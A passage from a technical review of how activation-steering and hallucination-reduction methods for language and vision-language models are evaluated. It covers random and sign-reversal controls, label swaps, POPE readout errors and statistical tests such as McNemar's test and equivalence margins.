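Raj didn't test random learned features, but did run a similar experiment that steered with the direction for one behaviour and measured another. The push was 20% of the usual length of the internal state. The other behaviour's score moved by about 0.036 on average at the most sensitive depth and by 0.006 to 0.016 elsewhere. The strengths differ from those in the main test, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but directions for other behaviours evidently had much smaller effects than 0.124.

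These results pool all seven behaviours and come from choices between two fixed answers. Hallucination steering failed in free-form answers. A language model graded the answers to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more of the behaviour. The last two columns below split the effect into a part that reverses when the steering reverses (half the difference between the two steered scores) and a part that stays the same (their average minus the unsteered score). The split is approximate because Raj chose the steering strength separately for each sign.

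| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up | Reversing part | Constant part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | +0.22 |

A general disturbance should appear in the part of the effect that stays the same when the steering direction is reversed. This part is small for sycophancy compared with the part that depends on the direction, but for hallucination it is the whole effect, because steering away from hallucination made the answers worse by as much as steering towards it. Reversing the sign is therefore a useful control by itself, and it requires no new directions.

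### Random directions that worked just as well

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for cognitive biases, such as shifting an estimate towards an irrelevant number or preferring whichever option comes first. They didn't test hallucination. They steered two much larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, away from four families of bias, and compared each learned direction with 100 random directions of equal length.

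| Family of bias | Llama: learned, random | Qwen: learned, random |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | −0.121, −0.111 | −0.120, −0.123 |
| Information processing | −0.116, −0.087 | −0.117, −0.100 |
| Social | −0.118, −0.100 | −0.119, −0.114 |
| Response | −0.130, −0.145 | −0.120, −0.122 |

The figures are changes in the share of biased responses. None of the eight differences between the random and learned directions is statistically significant, and the random directions did slightly better in three cases. On average, the random directions achieved 94% of the reduction that the learned ones did. Directions at right angles to the learned ones also did about as well, as did directions learned for a different family of bias (a reduction of 0.13, compared with 0.14 for the matching family).

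Huang and colleagues accept that these results are consistent with a general disturbance. But they also describe the learned directions' advantage as systematic and say it never reverses, which the three reversed cases contradict.

The two studies probably disagree so completely in large part because they use different scores. Raj's score could go up or down, and steering had to move it the intended way. The bias score counts particular patterns of wrong answers, such as consistently choosing the first option, and anything that disrupts the pattern can lower it. A model that has stopped working may therefore appear unbiased. In the early *CogBias* tests, strong steering brought the bias score to zero, while accuracy on elementary questions, such as the capital of France, fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0 and above. The comparison with random directions used a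 strength of 1.5. Some combinations of layer and strength did much less harm in later tests, so the damage may not explain every case. Raj only accepted strengths that kept the estimated loss on three general benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.

Hallucination scores also differ in how easily a random push can improve them. A caption that breaks down into repetition names few absent objects, so almost any strong push could improve the CHAIR score, and a random direction is an essential control there. On POPE, a broken model's accuracy falls towards 50%, so a random push is unlikely to raise the score much unless it happens to favour the right answer.

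### Does steering move a meaning or an answer symbol?

A direction can outperform every random direction and still do something other than intended. Suppose researchers build a direction from multiple-choice questions in which the desired answer is always option C. The direction might make the model favour the meaning of that answer, or just the letter C. Random directions do neither, so comparing against them doesn't show which effect the direction had.

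*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a steering direction favours an answer's meaning or its letter. In the main test, the model reads about a behaviour in a setting and decides whether social norms make it taboo, normal or expected. When the researchers built the directions, A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then kept the directions fixed and reassigned the letters on new questions. If A now stands for expected, a direction that favours the meaning "expected" should favour A, while a direction tied to the letter should still favour C.

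The table shows how much the log-probability margin between the desired answer and its opposite changed, after subtracting the effect of random directions of equal length. The figures are averages over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| A, B and C stand for | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
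| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Steering appears to work very well with the original labels. After each swap, the model still favours the original letter, and in two cases it moves away from the intended meaning.

To estimate how much of the effect comes from each, suppose that steering adds one amount to an answer's score for its letter and another for its meaning. Averaging over all six assignments cancels the contribution of meaning in the first column and that of the letter in the second, which leaves 3.60 for the letter and 1.02 for the meaning. These add up to 4.62, almost exactly the 4.63 observed with the original labels, so this simple account fits well. About a fifth of the apparent effect was a change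 in the model's judgement.

Gao and colleagues found that the effect depended on a symbol's place in its own series rather than on the particular letter. They replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, and also changed the order of the rows. A direction that favoured C also favoured Z and 3, the third symbols in their series, wherever they appeared in the list.

An intervention modelled on inference-time intervention, an early truthfulness method that shifts selected attention heads, also followed the symbol more than the meaning in the three models tested. But the result depends on the task. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, steering followed the symbol overall, though not in the Qwen model. On Social Chemistry 101, where the model judges actions as bad, ok or good, steering followed the meaning.

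None of these label swaps tested hallucination, but the same check would be easy to run on yes/no questions about images. Asking "Is the image free of chairs?" instead of "Is there a chair in the image?" reverses the correct answer without changing the picture. Steering that improves recognition should help with both questions, whereas steering that favours the word "No" should help with one and hurt with the other.

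### Does steering make a model more truthful?

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test with a random control. They subtracted Qwen2.5-7B's average internal state for factual answers from its average for hallucinated ones, then steered the model along the difference at one layer. They used a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, which measures how often the model gives the single correct answer the highest probability.

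Ten random directions gave scores between 32.1% and 34.2%. The learned direction did better than all ten at the strongest setting away from hallucination and worse than all ten at the strongest setting towards it, a difference of 5.8 points. These results, together with a steady trend between the two settings, suggest that the direction matters. But a random direction would beat ten others by chance one time in eleven, and the researchers call the experiment a pilot with one model and one dataset.

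In the same paper, the best direction for detecting hallucinations was not the best for steering. A trained linear classifier separated factual from hallucinated answers better than the difference of averages did, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.952 versus 0.834. But steering along the classifier's direction barely changed the score, which stayed between 32.5% and 33.0%.

Another problem is that the researchers derived the direction from answers they supplied. When they used it to classify 817 answers written by an instruction-tuned version of the model, the area under the curve was 0.477, no better than guessing. A direction built from the model's own errors was almost at right angles to the first. Steering that helps a model choose among given answers may therefore do little to reduce errors in the answers it writes.

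Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested the models' own answers to 500 trivia questions, using seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a direction from the difference between its average states for correct and incorrect answers. They added it once, just before the answer began, at six strengths, some positive and some negative. The models had given roughly 2,500 wrong answers, and none of the about 15,000 attempts to correct them produced a correct answer.

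Roy and colleagues also report 0% when the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, which is surprising because sampling alone should turn some wrong answers into right ones. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 10%, a fresh sample will be correct one time in ten without any steering. Perhaps the pushes ruined the output, or a fault in the experiment kept corrections from being counted.

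Two missing controls would help settle this. A second sample without steering would show how many corrections to expect by chance, and steering with random vectors of the same length would show whether any change of this size ruins the output. Even if the result holds, it applies only to a single change at one point in the text, whereas inference-time intervention, which raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA, shifts the state at every token.

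A third study measures something between the two. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, asked whether directions for truth change a model's probabilities for true completions in particular. Take the unfinished statement "The city of Riga is in". The correct completion is "Latvia", and the control is a random sequence with the same number of tokens. They pushed the internal state at the end of the unfinished statement forwards and backwards along the direction, and recorded the change in log-probability for each completion. With $\Delta_c$ for the correct completion and $\Delta_r$ for the random one, the effect specific to truth is

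$$\beta_3 = (\Delta_c^{+} - \Delta_c^{-}) - (\Delta_r^{+} - \Delta_r^{-})$$

If steering raises the probability of both completions equally, the two brackets cancel. This control keeps the steering direction fixed and varies the measurement, so it complements the random-direction control.

The researchers ran the test on 48 combinations of 16 models and three sets of statements, about cities, medicines and word meanings. They divided the size of each effect by the remaining variation in the data. At the strongest setting, their method for finding a truth direction, which uses every token of a statement, had an average effect of 0.439. The simple difference of averages, the kind of direction that most steering uses, had an effect of 0.155.

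Noise alone would make the average in these figures positive, because the measure ignores the sign of each effect. The random completion is also an easy comparison, because a change that made the model more confident in general would raise the probability of "Latvia" relative to an unrelated string of tokens, even if the direction had nothing to do with truth. A false but plausible completion such as "Estonia" would be a stricter control. The test also covers only changes in probability for short statements, so it doesn't show that a model would hallucinate less in its own answers.

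### Does steering change more than the threshold?

Even a direction that concerns the right meaning may only change how readily the model gives an answer. Most steering adds the same vector to every question. If $g$ describes how the margin responds to small changes in the internal state $x$, then

$$m(x + \alpha v) \approx m(x) + \alpha\, g \cdot v$$

When $g \cdot v$ is about the same for every question, steering adds about the same amount to every margin. This shifts the criterion without changing sensitivity.

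*FlipAct* (October 2026) reports such a pattern, in which steering moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. It also includes a comparison with a teacher that only favours "Yes", which is the steering equivalent of an answer-balancing control. Steering has to outperform this control to show that it helps the model tell true from false. A random direction is a poor substitute because it usually moves the criterion very little, so any direction that reliably favoured "Yes" would outperform it. The non-significant result doesn't rule out a change in sensitivity, since a small improvement could be hard to detect beside a large shift in the criterion.

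The abstention study shows a similar pattern for refusals, though it did not test whether the remaining answers were more accurate. Itai and colleagues report that random vectors had no effect on how often Qwen3-4B declined to answer, while their learned directions changed it markedly in the middle layers. In some of those layers, adding a direction made the model decline more ambiguous questions and more questions about invented things, as intended, but also more questions that it could have answered. The directions passed the random control, but at least part of their effect was to make the model decline more often in general, which lowers coverage (the share of questions answered).

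Their three directions, for ambiguous questions, unknown facts and harmful requests, shared a component, and each also affected the cases meant for the others. This fits the same explanation, though the model may also process the three kinds of question in partly the same way. A test could separate these explanations by comparing the steered model with an unmodified one that declines equally many answerable questions, and checking which declines more of the questions it should.

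## What else must be equal before two scores can be compared?

Every control described so far involves subtracting one score from another. The difference measures the effect of the method only if the two runs match in everything else, including how the evaluation parses the answers.

### A readout that compares the wrong tokens

In October 2026, Jayakumar and Thilak tried to reproduce published results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their unmodified model had an F1 of 82.21 on POPE's adversarial version, but three baselines they planned to compare it with scored 73.54, 79.30 and 81.00. One possible cause of the differences was the readout, the rule that turns a model's output into "Yes" or "No". Some evaluation code skips the generated text and compares the scores of two tokens, the lower-case words "yes" and "no".

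LLaVA never produced either of those tokens. On all 9,000 COCO questions, its first token was a capitalised "Yes" or "No" with a space in front. Its vocabulary has four tokens for each answer, because "yes" and "Yes" both exist with and without a leading space. The prompt ends with a marker that opens the model's turn, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, attaches a space to the word that follows. The two-token readout therefore compares two tokens that both scored lower than another token. Taking the highest score among all eight forms gives the same answer as greedy decoding, apart from rare ties.

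The accuracies in this table are calculated from the published counts.

| POPE version | Readout | Yes-rate | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Eight tokens | 41.1% | 87.1 | 88.3% |
| Random | Two tokens | 64.4% | 84.0 | 81.7% |
| Popular | Eight tokens | 43.4% | 85.0 | 86.0% |
| Popular | Two tokens | 70.7% | 79.6 | 75.4% |
| Adversarial | Eight tokens | 45.2% | 82.2 | 83.1% |
| Adversarial | Two tokens | 76.0% | 76.1 | 69.9% |

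On the adversarial version, LLaVA answered "No" 1,644 times, and the two-token readout counted 924 of those answers as "Yes". This corrected 264 wrong answers but made 660 right answers wrong. Accuracy fell by 13.2 points but F1 by only 6.1, because F1 favours a high rate of "Yes" answers.

The two unused tokens still seem to reflect which answer the model leans towards. The readout reversed 81% of the "No" answers about present objects and 50% of those about absent ones, so it strongly biases the measured answers towards "Yes". Someone who relied on the readout would conclude that LLaVA answers "Yes" far too often, when it actually does so slightly too rarely. A method that suppressed "Yes" could then appear to help while making the real answers worse. If a paper used this readout for the baseline but took the method's answers from the generated text, F1 could rise by six points with no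 change to the model.

### Other models and published baselines

Jayakumar and Thilak tested four more models. They compared LLaVA-1.5's two-token and eight-token readouts with a readout that looks up the right tokens for each model, and with a search for the first "yes" or "no" in the generated text. The table gives F1 on the adversarial version.

| Model | LLaVA's two tokens | LLaVA's eight tokens | Model's own tokens | Text search |
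|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76.1 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 70.7 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 66.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | 66.7 | 0.0 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 66.7 | 0.0 | 84.6 | 84.6 |

The last two models have different vocabularies, so LLaVA-1.5's token IDs stand for different tokens in them. Using those IDs to read the answer gives nearly the same result for every question, "Yes" where F1 is 66.7 and "No" where it is zero. Searching the decoded text for the answer can also fail. InstructBLIP's text didn't begin with the answer, so the search picked up a word from the wrong place.

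A fault that lowers F1 to 76.1 is harder to notice than one that lowers it to zero, because 76.1 looks like a normal score. In the six papers that Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed, the baseline for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial version ranges from 73.54 to 82.07. The two papers with the lowest baselines report the largest gains, 10.81 and 5.76 points. The other four have baselines of 79.30 or higher and report gains of 0.70 to 1.60 points. With the methods applied, the scores span only 4.35 points, about half the spread of the baselines. The model is the same in all six papers, so much of the variation in the gains probably comes from differences in how the baseline was run.

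This doesn't refute any of the gains. None of the six papers names its readout, and Jayakumar and Thilak couldn't confirm that any published method used the two-token version. Other differences, such as sampling instead of greedy decoding, could also explain a low baseline. A gain measured within one paper is still informative if both runs used the same correct readout.

### Prompt, numerical precision and computing effort

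The prompt format can affect results as much as a method does. Jayakumar and Thilak tested LLaVA-1.6-Mistral on 500 adversarial questions in two formats, its own and one written for LLaVA-1.5. The model answered yes to 41.4% of the questions in its own format and 54.6% in the LLaVA-1.5 format, a larger difference than VCD made on COCO in the tests by Yin and colleagues. Which format did better depended on the score used. F1 was higher in the LLaVA-1.5 format (87.2 versus 86.2), but accuracy, calculated from the published rates, was higher in the model's own format (87.4% versus 86.6%).

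Numerical precision seems to matter less in this comparison. Jayakumar and Thilak stored the model's parameters in 4 bits each to fit it on a small graphics card, and its accuracy averaged 85.8% over the three COCO versions. Bendre and colleagues ran the model in 16 bits and got 85.5%. Other differences between the two setups may have offset a loss from 4-bit storage, so this is only weak evidence that it is harmless.

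Even at the same precision, a few answers depend on rounding. In one of Jayakumar and Thilak's runs, the highest "Yes" and "No" scores were exactly equal on 8 of 3,000 questions. Bendre and colleagues' greedy baseline varied between 85.47% and 85.49% across repeated runs. Variation of this size matters only when the claimed gain is a few questions.

Methods also differ in how much computation they use. DoLa reuses layers that the model computes anyway and takes 1% to 8% longer per token, while VCD runs the whole model a second time on a noisy image. Huang recommends disclosing extra model calls and comparing methods at equal running time where the task allows it. For VCD, a baseline that uses the same amount of computation could ask each question in two wordings and average the margins. If that baseline did as well as VCD, a second run might still be worth the extra computation, but the noisy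 image would not explain the improvement.

### The same setting can favour one side

DoLa sometimes repeats sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning, so Chuang and colleagues added a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. They tried several strengths on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. The penalty improved DoLa's results on both and made the unmodified model's results worse. It may have hurt the unmodified model because worked solutions often have to repeat numbers and names.

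The paper sets the penalty at 1.2 but doesn't clearly state whether the unmodified model in the main comparison also used it. If it did, part of DoLa's lead may come from the penalty lowering the baseline's scores. If it didn't, the two runs differ in the penalty as well as in the contrast. DoLa's effect on these tasks ranges from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 4.0, so the penalty could account for a noticeable part of it. The penalty doesn't affect the FACTOR results, because there the model only scores continuations that are already written.

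A fairer comparison would let each side use the penalty that works best for it, chosen on separate data. The baseline and the controls should also get as many tuning attempts as the method. If someone tries ten settings that have no real effect, and each measured gain has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of the ten will appear to gain about 0.8 points on average. Real settings usually give similar answers, so their errors are correlated, which reduces this false gain but doesn't eliminate it.

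Testing the chosen setting on new questions removes this advantage. Chuang and colleagues, for example, tested a variant of DoLa that always subtracts the same layer. The best layer was 10 on one random sample of GSM8K problems and 2 on another, and using layer 10 on the second sample lowered accuracy.

### Counting answers fixed and answers broken

Even with everything else matched, two scores can differ because of the particular questions in the test. Both runs answer the same questions, so the relevant numbers are how many wrong answers the method corrects, $f$, and how many right answers it makes wrong, $b$. Huang recommends counting $f$ and $b$ separately, and Yin and colleagues ask researchers to report $b$.

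McNemar's test uses only these changed answers. In a 20-problem example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a method fixes eight answers and breaks one. If fixing and breaking were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The other 11 problems, which both runs get right or both get wrong, don't affect the result.

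One can also calculate a margin of error. For $N$ questions, the gain and its standard error are

$$\text{gain} = \frac{f-b}{N}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{f+b-\frac{(f-b)^2}{N}}$$

The hit and false-alarm rates derived earlier imply that VCD gave about 130 more correct "Yes" answers and 85 more false ones on the 3,000 COCO-random questions, for a net gain of 1.5 points. If VCD changed no other answers, then $f = 130$ and $b = 85$, and the standard error is about 0.49 points. The 95% interval for the gain (±1.96 standard errors) is roughly 0.5 to 2.5 points.

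These 215 changes are a minimum, because the rates show only the net effect. Some answers also switched from "Yes" to "No", but far fewer than from "No" to "Yes". If VCD had changed more than about 530 answers in total, the interval would include zero.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of paired analysis because two models usually do worse on the same questions. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions would give an interval from −0.2 to 3.2 points, and VCD's gain would no longer be distinguishable from zero. But even a narrow interval does not show what caused a gain.

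Sampling adds another source of error, since a second run may give different answers. On yes/no questions, researchers can avoid this by averaging the probabilities of the right answers instead of sampling answers. For captions, they can sample several per photograph. In an example by Miller with questions of evenly spread difficulty, two samples per question reduce the variance of the score by a third, and four by half. He advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variance, because that changes the model's behaviour.

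Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. Testing a method on nine POPE versions with three models gives 27 comparisons, so at the usual 5% level one or two differences could appear significant even if the method did nothing. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, corrects for this across all the comparisons made, including any left out of the paper.

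### Several questions about one photograph

The calculation for VCD treated the 3,000 questions as independent, but POPE asks six about each photograph. If a photograph is dark or crowded, a method may change several of its answers together, and those changes provide less evidence than the same number spread over different photographs. With $m$ questions per photograph and an average correlation $\rho$ between the changes, the standard error grows by a factor of about

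$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

At $m = 6$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the factor is 1.22, and VCD's interval widens to between 0.3 and 2.7 points. At a correlation of about 0.3, the interval reaches zero. The real correlation is unknown, but it could be small because a strong push towards "Yes" on one photograph corrects answers about present objects and introduces errors about absent ones, so the changes partly cancel.

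On other benchmarks, the correction can be large. Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Messing in which the standard errors from typical evaluations were 40% to 60% too small. If VCD's standard error were 40% too small, correcting it would be just enough to extend VCD's interval past zero.

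To handle the problem, Bendre and colleagues drew whole photographs at random with replacement, kept all the questions about each one together, and recalculated the result 10,000 times. Keeping the questions together matters even more when researchers pool the three COCO versions, because those versions share their "Yes" questions.

### When a method only ties with its control

A method that doesn't significantly beat its control may still be better, but by less than the test could detect. If exactly one of them is right on 7% of the questions, a single version of POPE has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 1.4 points. Detecting a half-point difference would take more than 22,000 questions, before any correction for questions that share a photograph. VCD's leads of 0.3 and 0.4 points over the "Answer Yes if possible" prompt with QwenVL are therefore too small to show which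 is better.

Showing that two methods are practically equal requires a different test. Researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and check whether the difference is significantly smaller than the margin in both directions. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calls this the standard approach. At the 5% level, it is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies within the margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) used a margin of 0.3 rating points, smaller than any difference its judge had detected in pilot tests.

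A CLIP correction and a uniform push towards "No" gave the same number of right answers on the 3,000 adversarial questions. Even with equal scores, they would count as equivalent within a margin of half a point only if exactly one of them was right on at most about 83 questions, or about 330 for a margin of one point. The published totals show that there were at least 16 such questions, but there could have been many more.

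Researchers have to choose the margin before seeing the results, since almost any two scores will count as equal if the margin is wide enough. *Accuracy Without Grounding* (2026) replaced videos with a black screen to test how much models rely on visual input. For one pair of models, an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points supported the claim that they did equally well without the video. The same margin would be useless for most claims about POPE, because VCD's 1.5-point gain on COCO-random would count as no difference. A margin for a control should be well below the gain the method is supposed to explain.

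Researchers who can't agree on a margin can report the smallest one that their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For VCD's selectivity of 0.523, where 0.5 is chance, that margin is about 0.05. The data therefore rule out more than weak selectivity on LLaVA's "Yes" answers, which is consistent with the oracle check by Bendre and colleagues.
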